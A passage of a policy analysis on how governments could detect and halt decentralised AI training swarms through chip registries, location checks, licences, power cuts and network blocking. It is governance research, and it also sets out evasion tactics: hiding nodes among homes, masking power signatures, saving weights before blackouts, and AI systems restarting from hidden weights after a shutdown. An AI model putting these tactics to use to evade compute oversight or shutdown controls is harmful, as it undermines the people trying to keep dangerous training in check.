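Here η_H accounts for the drift between nodes that train alone for H steps at a time. It is about 0.91 for a model with 250 billion parameters when H is 50. Compressing the updates 150-fold loses only 1 per cent (η_comp). If nodes hold stages of the model instead of whole copies, they also have to compress activations, and η_act accounts for that loss. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging replicas that were trained on different text. This factor, η_rep, ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 in the runs Rahman modelled.

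Small nodes also have little memory, so the developer has to train a fairly small model on an enormous amount of text, which produces a worse model than spending the same computation on a larger one. To account for this, the last column of the table gives the size of a well-proportioned centralised run that would produce an equally good model.

| Target (FLOP) | Nodes | Chips in each node | Hardware cost | Equally good centralised run (FLOP) |
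|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 16 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 16 GH200s | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 50 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 16 H100s | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

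The proposed agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, the European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties above 10^25, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. Rahman concludes that a developer could evade all three.

That is true of the computation, but the threat at the top end looks smaller in the last column. A developer who spent $3.8 billion to pass California's threshold would get a model about as good as one from a centralised run on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Rahman considers this measure too harsh for moderate overtraining, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. But the model in the bottom row would train on about 51 times the ideal amount of text for its size, which is well beyond moderate.

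The bottom rows are also the least certain. The efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters, and the simulator extrapolates them up to 250-fold in replicas and 10- to 300-fold in model size. With eight stages and cautious assumptions about compressing activations, the quality-adjusted result of a 2,000-node run falls by 49 per cent. Some assumptions also favour the developer, including tens of trillions of tokens of good text and two years without an informer. Even so, Rahman finds that six-month runs would pass the thresholds by wide margins.

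The top rows are better supported. Covenant-72B's training over the internet has already reached almost half of 10^24 FLOP, and it compressed its updates about nine times as much as the simulator's original setting allowed for.

### What would give the nodes away

Rahman rates six ways of catching such a developer and recommends the first four in the table. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested any of these methods against a hidden training run.

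| Method | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on unregistered memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

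Bandwidth caps would work if a government were willing to impose them. Limiting every node to 10 megabits a second would raise the cost of a 10^25 run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But the nodes could be among ordinary homes, so the cap would have to apply to nearly everyone. Monitoring traffic is much less promising, because the data are encrypted and each node needs less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average American upload speed of 57.

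Whistleblowers are useful because a secret developer with hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them might talk. Rahman suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Senator Warner's office (2026) announced in May that the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling. These rewards would be less effective against a swarm, because somebody who runs one machine at home needs no staff and usually knows little about the other participants.

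Investigators would also have trouble tracing a swarm through its spending. A company that spends $441 million on chips is easy to notice, but a swarm's members each buy their own. However, investigators can join an open swarm to collect members' addresses, which they could not do with a secret company.

The proposed limit on memory closes a gap in the rule about 16 H100s. Fifty A100s have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but about three times as much memory (4,000 gigabytes against 1,280). If clusters had to stay below both limits, the developer would need about five times as many nodes for a model of equal quality, and a 10^25 run would cost about 50% more. The limit could also push the developer towards splitting the model into stages, which would make it easier to break.

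Inspectors who find one node may find evidence there that leads to others. Since a training run can continue without its missing nodes, Rahman recommends inspecting the whole suspected network at the same time. The largest run in the simulation has two stages, with 2,353 copies of each. To halt it, inspectors would need to seize at least 2,353 sites, all holding the same stage, before the developer could copy that stage elsewhere. By comparison, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites at short notice 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

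### Registries, location checks and licences

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Starting one would be fairly easy because fewer than two dozen plants made the most advanced types of chip in 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024), recommends tracking chips through this narrow supply chain instead of trying to find secret data centres, partly because training methods now let many small sites act as one. A registry would give investigators the name and address of a chip's last reported owner, but it would miss unreported sales and would not show what the chip is computing.

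Location checks could show when a chip has moved. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server measures how long this took. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, a round trip of t milliseconds puts the chip at most

100 × t kilometres

from the server. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres and can't be in China. (A strict limit uses the speed of light in a vacuum, which makes the distance half as large again.) The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner. To fake a location, the owner would have to extract the secret key and put it in another device near the server. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem.

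*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and rates how close each is to use. It includes an estimate that running several dozen location servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the servers would only place a chip within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, which is far too large to search, so investigators would need the registry or an internet address to find the building. If many chips in one area suddenly stopped replying, that would suggest somebody was hiding them.

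Offline licensing, unlike a registry or a location check, can switch chips off. Each chip would need a signed licence that runs out after a certain time or amount of computing, and the authorities could stop the chip by not renewing the licence. In one design, a chip without a valid licence slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Another design puts thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, each of which checks the licence independently and controls an essential part. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors.

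| Method | What it finds | Can it stop a node? | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | The owner on record | No | Needs engineering work |
| Location check | The region | No | Needs engineering work if done in software |
| Offline licence | Nothing by itself | Yes | Needs research and development |
| Inspection and seizure | What is at a suspected site | Yes | Available now |

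Licensing would work well against a swarm only if the authorities knew which chips belonged to it. Otherwise they would have to stop every chip in a region, including those of hospitals and banks. If licences last 30 days and expire evenly through the month, refusing renewals stops only about 3 per cent of the chips each day, and the swarm could copy its stages to other machines in the meantime. The authorities could prevent this by making all licences expire at the same time.

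Owners can also attack a chip physically. They might disturb its voltage while it checks the licence, or probe its circuits for the secret key. Ansari argues that the most elaborate physical attacks don't scale, since even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. In a swarm, a software flaw would be more dangerous than these attacks, because one participant could publish it and all the others could use it.

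### Chips that are already in use

According to Rahman, no chip in use today has offline licensing, and manufacturers can't add it later unless the chip already has suitable firmware (its built-in control software). Location checks are further along in development. The H100 has a sealed area that could sign the chip's replies to these checks, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, cites working prototypes on that chip.

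Nvidia has built its own location software. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes it as an optional update that uses the chip's sealed area and the delay in its communications. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that Nvidia would offer it first for Blackwell, its newest generation at the time, and was still examining whether it could support the two older ones, Hopper and Ampere. The three chips that the developer in Rahman's simulation buys all belong to these older generations, the H100 and GH200 to Hopper and the A100 to Ampere.

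The software is also easy to avoid, because the owner has to install it and somebody who wanted to hide a node would leave it out. According to Parameter, Nvidia says that the software only reads data and can't disable a chip. It is useful to honest companies that want to track their chips, and to regulators who deal with those companies. A training run can also mix chips of different types, so a developer could add old, untraceable machines to newer ones.

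### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require American exporters to make it possible to check whether AI chips have reached banned destinations. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes chip-tracking requirements, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on course to pass the measures within days.

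The act leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) mentions on-site audits, legal declarations and location trackers as possibilities, and estimates that the department would need ten more employees. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the audits need only be "periodic", so owners might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The committee's version gave the department a year to require these safeguards, up from 180 days in the original bill.

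Even a strict version would do little to halt a swarm. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June, does not direct the department to require off-switches or physical changes to chips. Nor does it direct the department to cover chips inside the United States, or chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. If the final law keeps these limits, it will help investigators trace data-centre chips abroad, but it won't cover American nodes or home graphics cards. The amendment allows the department to record where each exported chip is and who uses it, but doesn't require this.

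### Nvidia's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has built similar software, so infeasibility is probably the weaker objection.

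Nvidia's argument about trust is stronger. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator alleged that Nvidia's chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied building in any hidden access. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that tracking and backdoors raise the same problem for Nvidia, because foreign customers who distrust its chips may buy others.

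Supporters of the act reply that measuring a delay requires no backdoor. They are right about the technology, though customers may still be suspicious. But their reply covers only location checks. Halting a swarm through its chips would require the power to disable them, and the backdoor objection applies much more strongly to that power. The state that controlled the licences would have leverage over every country that imported the chips. Criminals or a hostile government could cause enormous damage by knocking out the licensing service when renewals were due.

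One proposal is to require several governments to agree before anyone can withhold a licence. This would make abuse less likely, but it would also slow an emergency shutdown, and Ansari found no detailed design for it. Rules that favoured automatic renewal would protect ordinary users if the licensing service failed, but would make it harder to stop a dangerous model quickly.

### Data centres, small clusters and homes

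Large data centres are the easiest to reach. Their owners are known companies with managers who can carry out an order, and one order can stop hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing power at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, which could fit in about 50 data centres the size of the largest.

It takes far more small clusters than large ones to hold the same computing power. If 1 per cent of the world's total were in clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, there would be nearly 10,000 of them, in universities, offices and rented rooms. Officers would have to visit each one, and its owner might not cooperate. They would have to take the chips and any disks with saved weights.

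Home graphics cards are the hardest to reach because they sit in private houses, where search powers are usually narrower, and nobody keeps a register of them. A swarm would also need relatively few. Pluralis-8B used 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP in 40 days, with about 60 contributors at a time. At the same pace per machine, a 10^25 FLOP run lasting 740 days would need about 1,250 contributors at a time, plus 21 times as many of the machines that Pluralis supplied itself. A larger model would probably run less efficiently on such machines, but even several times that number of contributors is small compared with the number of people who own a suitable card.

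A swarm of home machines could therefore train a fairly large model without using a data centre. It would still have trouble keeping up with frontier companies, because it would need to attract a good share of the chips in large data centres, which governments can reach quickly.

### Why cutting off new chips is slow

A government that can't find the existing chips could still try to stop a swarm from getting new ones. This is easier to enforce than a search of homes because few factories make the chips, but the chips already sold last for years.

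Meta's figures give a rough idea of how long. It had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. That is one failure for every

16,384 × 54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 50,700

chip-hours, or nearly six years of continuous use per chip. Suppose every failure destroyed a chip and the rate stayed the same. A swarm that got no new chips would still have 84 per cent of them after one year, 71 per cent after two and half after four. Over a two-year training run, it would lose only about 15 per cent of the total work.

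In reality, owners can repair many of these failures. If only one in five failures destroyed a chip, half the chips would still work after 20 years. But Meta's chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often.

The defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Even if every chip failure were permanent, Chinese owners would lose no more than about 23 per cent of their existing chips in those 18 months. Some new chips would also get past the controls. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, through front companies.

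A ban would do more to make a swarm fall behind its rivals than to stop it. The computing power a dollar buys has been growing by about 37 per cent a year, so after four years the rivals could buy 3.5 times as much for the same money. That gap might make the swarm less attractive to paying customers, but its existing model would still work.

Offline licences would take just as long to spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If chipmakers started now, enough would be in use between about 2032 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and a small group of governments may no longer be able to insist on the controls.

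### Whether control is possible at all

The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller rejects the whole approach. He argues that the hardware behind AI is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all the world's networked computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

The usual reply is that a frontier-sized run still takes a great many chips. A government doesn't need to control every computer to stop one, because ordinary computers contribute very little. In Rahman's simulation, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP takes more than 75,000 H100s at 4,706 sites. Such chips come from few factories and cost about $25,000 each, so they are much easier to track than computers in general.

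This reply is convincing for the most powerful models of the day, but it weakens over time for any fixed level of ability. Better software has been cutting the computation needed to train an equally good model by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^24 in a little over four years, and Rahman's developer needs only two nodes for a run of that size. Even if strict regulation slowed efficiency gains to 50 per cent a year, the computation needed would fall tenfold in less than six years. Control over chips can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some years, but Mueller's objection becomes harder to answer the longer the delay has to last.

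## Cutting the electricity

A power cut works within seconds, whereas controls on chips take years to spread. It also spares the authorities from searching a building and removing machines. But utilities cut power by meter, line or district, not by computation, so a cut also affects anything else on the node's supply. Whether it can single out a swarm depends on how much power each node draws and who else shares the line.

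### What a node draws

An H100 draws up to 700 watts and an A100 up to 400, so a node of 16 H100s needs about 11 kilowatts for its chips and a node of 50 A100s needs 20. The rest of the server hardware roughly doubles this. Nvidia rates its eight-chip servers at up to 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and 6.5 with A100s, excluding air conditioning.

Rahman simulates a network of 625 A100 nodes that matches the training computation of Llama 3.1-405B. Its chips would draw 12.5 megawatts in total, spread over 625 sites.

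| Consumer | Average or continuous draw | Equivalent in average American homes |
|---|---|---|
| Home computer with one fast graphics card | About 0.6 kW | Half |
| Average American home | About 1.2 kW | 1 |
| Average American business customer | About 8 kW | 7 |
| Node of 16 H100s | 11 kW for the chips, 20 kW with servers | 9 to 17 |
| Node of 50 A100s | 20 kW for the chips, 41 kW with servers | 17 to 34 |
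| 625 nodes of 50 A100s | 12.5 to 25 MW | 10,000 to 21,000 |
| One AI data centre approved in Texas in July 2026 | 260 MW | 217,000 |

Some single customers seeking a grid connection in Texas want more than a gigawatt of power, at least 40 times as much as the whole 625-node network (Kang, 2026, *ERCOT Large Load Modeling Requirements and Model Quality Test*).

### What a utility could notice

A utility that looked for training nodes in houses would find them by their electricity use. Many meters record consumption at least once an hour, and a household's use rises in the evening and falls at night, while a training node draws the same power around the clock. Sixteen H100s and their servers would also use about 14,700 kilowatt-hours a month, against roughly 900 for an average home. Rahman writes that nodes below the monitoring threshold would be undetectable by thermal and electrical means,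 which is about right for a node in a business but too strong for one in a house.

A search of electricity bills would also flag Bitcoin miners and indoor cannabis growers, whose bills are similar. If it flagged one in a thousand of the roughly 140 million American household customers, investigators would have 140,000 addresses to visit. Even if all 625 nodes were among them, fewer than one visit in 200 would find a node. The same node would hardly stand out in an office block, a cold store or a small factory. A single graphics card in a home uses less power than a portable heater.

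Electricity meters might reveal nodes that train whole copies of the model, because these nodes pause at the same time. Covenant-72B's participants computed for 20 minutes and then synchronised for 70 seconds, during which their chips probably drew less power. A meter that records only every 15 minutes would average this into a dip of at most 8 per cent. Readings taken every minute could show simultaneous dips at hundreds of addresses, a pattern few other businesses would produce. Owners could hide the pattern by giving the chips filler work during the pause, which would raise their bills slightly.

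### Disconnecting a known address

Once investigators have an address, the local utility can disconnect its power. Many household meters contain a switch that the utility can operate remotely within minutes. Larger customers' meters often lack this switch, so a crew has to go to the site.

Disconnecting a node at its meter is the most precise way to cut a swarm's electricity, but it also cuts power to everything else on that meter. In a house, that includes the heating, the refrigerator and any medical equipment. If the node is in rented space in a commercial data centre, the utility can only cut off the whole building, so it would be better to ask the building's operator to switch off the node's rack.

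The main advantage of cutting the electricity over a raid is that one control room can disconnect many addresses at once, before the swarm can copy a threatened stage to other nodes. Twenty simultaneous disconnections are much easier to organise than twenty simultaneous raids. But the United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, so twenty nodes across the country could have nearly twenty different suppliers, and the authorities would have to coordinate them all. Nodes abroad would need the help of foreign governments.

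Disconnection also leaves the machines with their owners. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which the owner can drive to another address. A determined participant could be back online within a day, so the authorities would still need to seize the hardware to keep the node off.

### Curtailing large loads as a class

Grid operators already have ways to make big customers use less when electricity runs short. Texas, whose main grid operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has gone further than most places because data centres are arriving there so fast. Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, reports that data centres make up almost 90 per cent of the large customers waiting to connect.

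The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), usually called Senate Bill 6, sets different conditions for different kinds of curtailment.

| Kind of curtailment | Who is covered | What ERCOT can require |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to backup | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts with backup generators for at least half their demand | Run the generators or use less power, once other reserves are exhausted |
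| Compulsory cuts | Customers connected at transmission voltage after 2025, except critical industry and gas facilities | Use less power whenever ERCOT is ordering cuts across the grid |
| Paid cuts | Volunteers with a demand of at least 75 megawatts | Use less power after at least 24 hours' notice, until the emergency ends |

The Public Utility Commission of Texas may lower the current 75-megawatt threshold for connection standards if it finds this necessary. A single site would need about 3,700 nodes of 16 H100s each to reach that threshold. A threshold low enough to cover one such node would also cover supermarkets and schools.

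The compulsory cuts have no minimum size, but they apply only to customers on the high-voltage transmission network. *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, by the law firm Butler Snow, interprets the act the same way. Homes and small businesses get their power from lower-voltage local lines, so none of the three rules covers small nodes. The rules also exclude large data centres that connected before 2026, unless they expand or volunteer.

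Power to the sites that are covered can be cut quickly. In July 2026 the commission approved a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm, on the condition that it could shed its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that the site must disconnect itself with a physical breaker if necessary. Its developer and future operator had argued that forcing the whole site offline was disproportionate. Other customers sign contracts to cut their consumption in emergencies, and ERCOT's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026) lists versions of these contracts with response times of 10 and 30 minutes.

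These rules are designed to protect the grid and may not stop a model. ERCOT should give the 260-megawatt site an hour's notice when practicable, which is plenty of time to copy the weights elsewhere. A customer can also reduce demand on the grid by switching to backup generators, which keep the chips running. Chris Talley of the company GridTracker told Utility Dive that data centres built beside power plants now essentially need full backup capacity, though he called this an untested assumption. If he is right, the curtailment rules will give new data centres a reason to depend less on the grid, and a government that wanted to stop their chips would have to order the operators to shut them down.

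Suddenly switching off a large site also disturbs other customers, because a grid has to match generation to consumption at every moment. Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Events*, describes data centres and cryptocurrency miners that immediately reduced their consumption when the voltage was disturbed, and treats such losses as a risk to the system. By then, approved large customers in Texas had drawn as much as 3,352 megawatts at once, about 4 per cent of the state's record demand. In July 2026 Texas approved standards meant to keep data centres connected during disturbances. According to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, an industry representative threatened to sue if the requirements substantively affected her members.

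A state can also refuse to connect new sites. DiGangi (2026) notes in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data-centre connections in August 2026 while Texas audited the queue. Such a pause limits growth but doesn't affect chips that already have power.

Cutting power to large electricity users would shut down any of the swarm's nodes in big data centres, along with the computing that banks, hospitals and other businesses run in the same buildings. This could cripple a frontier-sized run that depended on those chips. A swarm of small clusters and home machines would keep running, while competing AI companies, which own most of the big data centres, would lose their computing power.

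### Blacking out an area

An area blackout shuts down every node that has no backup power, including those nobody has found. The grid operator orders it, and local utilities carry it out within minutes by switching off whole neighbourhoods. Two recent outages, both unrelated to AI, illustrate the harm this can cause.

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment in Texas while people were turning up their heating. ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered utilities to cut demand by up to 20,000 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the total, to keep the grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two thirds from the cold. Not all of these deaths were due to the power cuts, but homes without heating were a large part of the disaster. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas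 estimated the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion.

The cuts were also poorly aimed. Utilities had planned to rotate them so that nobody would be without power for long, but so many lines served hospitals and other essential users that too few were left to rotate. Some districts stayed dark for days while others never lost power. Some cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. Most large data centres that lost power ran on generators.

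Suppose all 625 of Rahman's nodes had been in Texas, spread among the other customers and without backup power. Cuts on this scale would have stopped about a quarter of them, which together draw around 6 megawatts with their servers. For every watt cut from the nodes, other people would have lost more than 3,000 watts. The 640-node swarm described earlier would almost never lose its model if about a quarter of its nodes, chosen at random, stopped.

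The Iberian blackout was more complete. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grid collapsed within seconds across mainland Spain and Portugal. Trains stopped, card payments failed, and it took until the next morning to restore electricity almost everywhere. Spain's main employers' federation estimated the economic loss at about €1.6 billion. Several people died, including three members of one family who were poisoned by fumes from a home generator. The harm was far smaller than in Texas, probably because the outage was shorter and the weather was mild.

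During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, recorded an almost immediate fall of about 60 per cent in traffic from Spain. Over the next five hours it fell to about 80 per cent below normal. Traffic from Portugal fell by half at first and later by about 90 per cent. Large data centres generally kept running on generators, while mobile networks gradually failed as the batteries at their masts ran down. A similar blackout would therefore shut down most of a swarm's home nodes in seconds, but it could leave the best-equipped ones running and connected for hours. Nodes in other countries would not lose power.

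### Batteries, generators and solar panels

Small nodes are the easiest to keep running without the grid. A common home battery stores 13.5 kilowatt-hours. It would run a home computer with one graphics card for about 22 hours, but a node of 16 H100s for only 40 minutes. The larger node could use a diesel generator, which would burn about 150 litres a day. The owner would need regular fuel deliveries, and neighbours might complain about the noise.

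In a sunny place, a 400-watt solar panel produces around 1.8 kilowatt-hours a day on average. Eight panels, with a battery for the night, could run the home computer indefinitely. The H100 node would need more than 270, a small solar farm that is easy to see from the air. A permanent power cut would thus favour the smallest nodes, which contribute least to training but may be able to run a finished model.

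An office backup battery lasts several minutes, which is long enough to save the weights. An ordinary solid-state disk that writes 2 gigabytes a second can store the 11 gigabytes of a Pluralis-8B stage in about 6 seconds. With the weights saved, a blackout would only pause the model, and few governments could keep a region's power off for more than a few days.

### Building a shutdown into the grid

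Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes that people keep a physical means of rapidly shutting down all large-scale power generation and distribution in case AI systems escape human control. No cyberattack should be able to bypass it. Restarting the power would require two people to prove their identity physically, so that an AI system could not turn it back on.

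He treats cutting the electricity as a last resort, after isolating individual systems and then closing data centres and networks. A widespread shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, so he would reserve it for cases in which humanity was about to lose control completely. It would need very strong evidence and the highest political approval. He generally opposes automatic triggers for such a shutdown because a false alarm would be so destructive.

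Gruetzemacher gives no estimate of the cost. The United States has more than 12,000 power plants of at least 1 megawatt, many of them solar and wind farms with nobody on site. Keeping two people at every plant day and night would take about ten employees per plant, or 120,000 in all. At $100,000 per employee, that would cost $12 billion a year. A few regional control rooms would cost much less, but their commands would have to travel over communication links, which an AI system might attack. Limiting the scheme to the largest plants would also save money, but smaller plants could then keep supplying some areas.

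He does not discuss the risk of abuse either, which is a serious objection. A government could use the same controls against a rebellious region, or threaten to. Requiring two people to authorise a shutdown would prevent one official from acting alone, but it would not stop a cabinet that agreed to do it. A strict lock on restarting is also dangerous, because hospitals would have to wait for power if the authorised people could not be reached after a false alarm.

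Gruetzemacher suggests that the damage an incident threatens should be at least comparable to the damage the response would do. For a swarm, the test should also allow for the chance that the blackout fails. A shutdown is worth ordering only if

p × s × H > L

where p is the probability that the model really is as dangerous as officials fear, s is the chance that a blackout would prevent the harm, H is the size of that harm and L is the harm from the blackout. Suppose a regional blackout costs $100 billion, within the range for Texas, and p is 50 per cent. If the blackout had a 5 per cent chance of working, because most nodes were elsewhere or had backup power, the model would have to threaten more than $4 trillion of damage. If it were nearly certain to work, $200 billion would be enough. The case for a blackout therefore depends heavily on where the nodes are, which the authorities may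 not know.

Public money can reduce L. In May 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas announced funding for backup power at hospitals, nursing homes, emergency centres and water utilities (*PUC of Texas Adopts Rule for Texas Backup Power Package Program*, 2026). The programme is for extreme weather and other emergencies, but it would also protect people during a deliberate shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown when they expect society to cope with it. That helps if the danger is real, but it also makes the authority to order one easier to misuse.

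Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI system could start again as soon as the measures against it are relaxed, perhaps from weights hidden on ordinary people's devices. He suggests that authorities who have cut the power might disable the networks before restoring it. Heating, hospitals and water pumps could then run again while the nodes still could not communicate with one another.

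## Cutting communications

Long's only example of a physical measure was disrupting communication infrastructure. How effective that would be depends on how the swarm divides its work, since a cut that stops one kind of swarm within seconds may barely delay another.

### What an interruption does

A node with a full copy of the model needs the network only to synchronise, so it can work through a short interruption. During a longer one, it can wait or keep training alone. Rahman finds that network delay has no significant effect on this kind of training, because sending an update takes far longer than a signal's round trip.

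A node that holds one stage of a model stops working as soon as its links fail. This also applies when a swarm runs a finished model in stages, because every token of an answer has to pass through all of them, so a cut would stop the answer partway through.

| Interruption | Training with whole copies | Training in stages | Using a model that runs in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node offline for ten minutes | Usually loses nothing | Loses that node's work for ten minutes | Requests take another route |
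| A country cut off, with its internal links intact | Continues on both sides | Continues on any side that holds every stage | Works on any side that holds every stage |
| Every node cut off from every other | Continues, but the copies drift apart | Stops | Stops |

The middle row matters most for a government, because cutting a swarm in two may leave the government with two models to stop. If half of the 640 nodes in the earlier example lost contact with the other half, each group would almost certainly hold all 32 stages, and therefore a complete model. A group with 30 per cent of the nodes would very probably have a complete model too, but a group with 10 per cent almost certainly would not.

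### When the parts reconnect

After a split, the two sides have different weights. They can average them or keep one set and discard the other. Averaging is risky after a long separation. Rahman compares training to going downhill: if two replicas have descended parallel valleys, their average may lie on the hill between them. The drift factor in his simulator, for H steps between synchronisations, is

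η_H = 1 − α × log₁₀(H)

where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. If H is 10,000, which is about six days at Pluralis-8B's pace, the formula gives 0.8, a loss of a fifth of the work. That is a long extrapolation from the 500 steps at which Douillard and colleagues found little loss, so the real figure could be much worse.

Keeping only the larger side's weights is safer. If 30 per cent of the nodes were cut off for a week, the swarm would lose about two days' worth of its normal training. It would lose the same amount if those nodes were switched off, so a split need never set training back more than a power cut of the same length. The returning nodes would need to download the current weights, which for a model the size of Covenant-72B total about 145 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The download would take about an hour and a half at 200 megabits a second.

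A swarm that protects its weights with random matrices would have to discard one side, because each side would have drawn its own matrices during the split and the two sides' stages would no longer match.

The cut-off side might also be unable to reach the blockchain that pays it, and the protocol might take its stakes for leaving without notice. Good verification would reduce these losses, because if the isolated nodes kept proofs of their work, the rest of the swarm could check it later and pay for it.

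### Selective blocking

An internet provider can see the addresses at both ends of an encrypted connection, the timing and the amount of data, but not the weights or activations being sent. It can often see the server's name too, because many secure web connections reveal it in their opening message. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes how Iran's national firewall uses these names to block websites. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the final destination by sending all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another server.

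The amount of data a node sends is weak evidence that it is training a model. Each Covenant-72B update was about 2 gigabytes, judging by the compression method. Uploading one every 21 minutes takes an average of 12.5 megabits a second, which a business might also use to back up files or stream its security cameras. Simultaneous bursts at hundreds of addresses would be more suspicious, but nodes can spread each upload over the whole interval. Stage nodes send and receive all day, so they are easier to notice in homes, where most traffic is downloads. Rahman warns that a regulator who finds a node might still be unable to prove that it belongs to a training run.

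Blocking is more practical if investigators have already joined the swarm and collected its nodes' IP addresses. Internet providers could then drop traffic to those addresses or disconnect the customers. This harms a household less than cutting its electricity, and it is easier to organise in the United States, where a few large companies connect most homes to the internet but many separate utilities supply the power. But a node's owner can reconnect through a mobile phone, a neighbour's connection or a satellite dish. Home IP addresses also change. Some providers put many customers behind one address, so blocking it may cut off other customers.

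Shared services cause a similar problem on a larger scale. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that part of an Iranian video company's network stayed reachable from abroad throughout the shutdown. That part used a foreign content-delivery company's addresses, and blocking them would have disrupted the company's other customers. Covenant-72B exchanged its updates through Cloudflare's storage, so blocking the storage addresses would have disrupted many uninvolved businesses. Ordering Cloudflare to close the accounts would have been far more precise.

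A government can also block everything except approved users and services. Aceto and colleagues conclude that such an allowlist defeats almost every circumvention tool that relies on ordinary local connections. After its January shutdown, Iran allowed services such as Google, GitHub and ChatGPT but kept many others blocked. In a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants for international access had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. Under these rules, home nodes could exchange updates only if an approved service carried their files.

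An allowlist would therefore stop most of a swarm's traffic without anyone having to identify it, but it would also block much legitimate work. *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* notes that Iran's efforts to block VPNs and secure web connections can disrupt company payment systems, email and login checks.

### Iran's shutdowns in 2026

Iran cut itself off from the global internet twice in 2026. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during mass protests, and lasted about two and a half weeks. The second began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked the country, and ended on 26 May. It lasted more than twice as long as the training run of Pluralis-8B.

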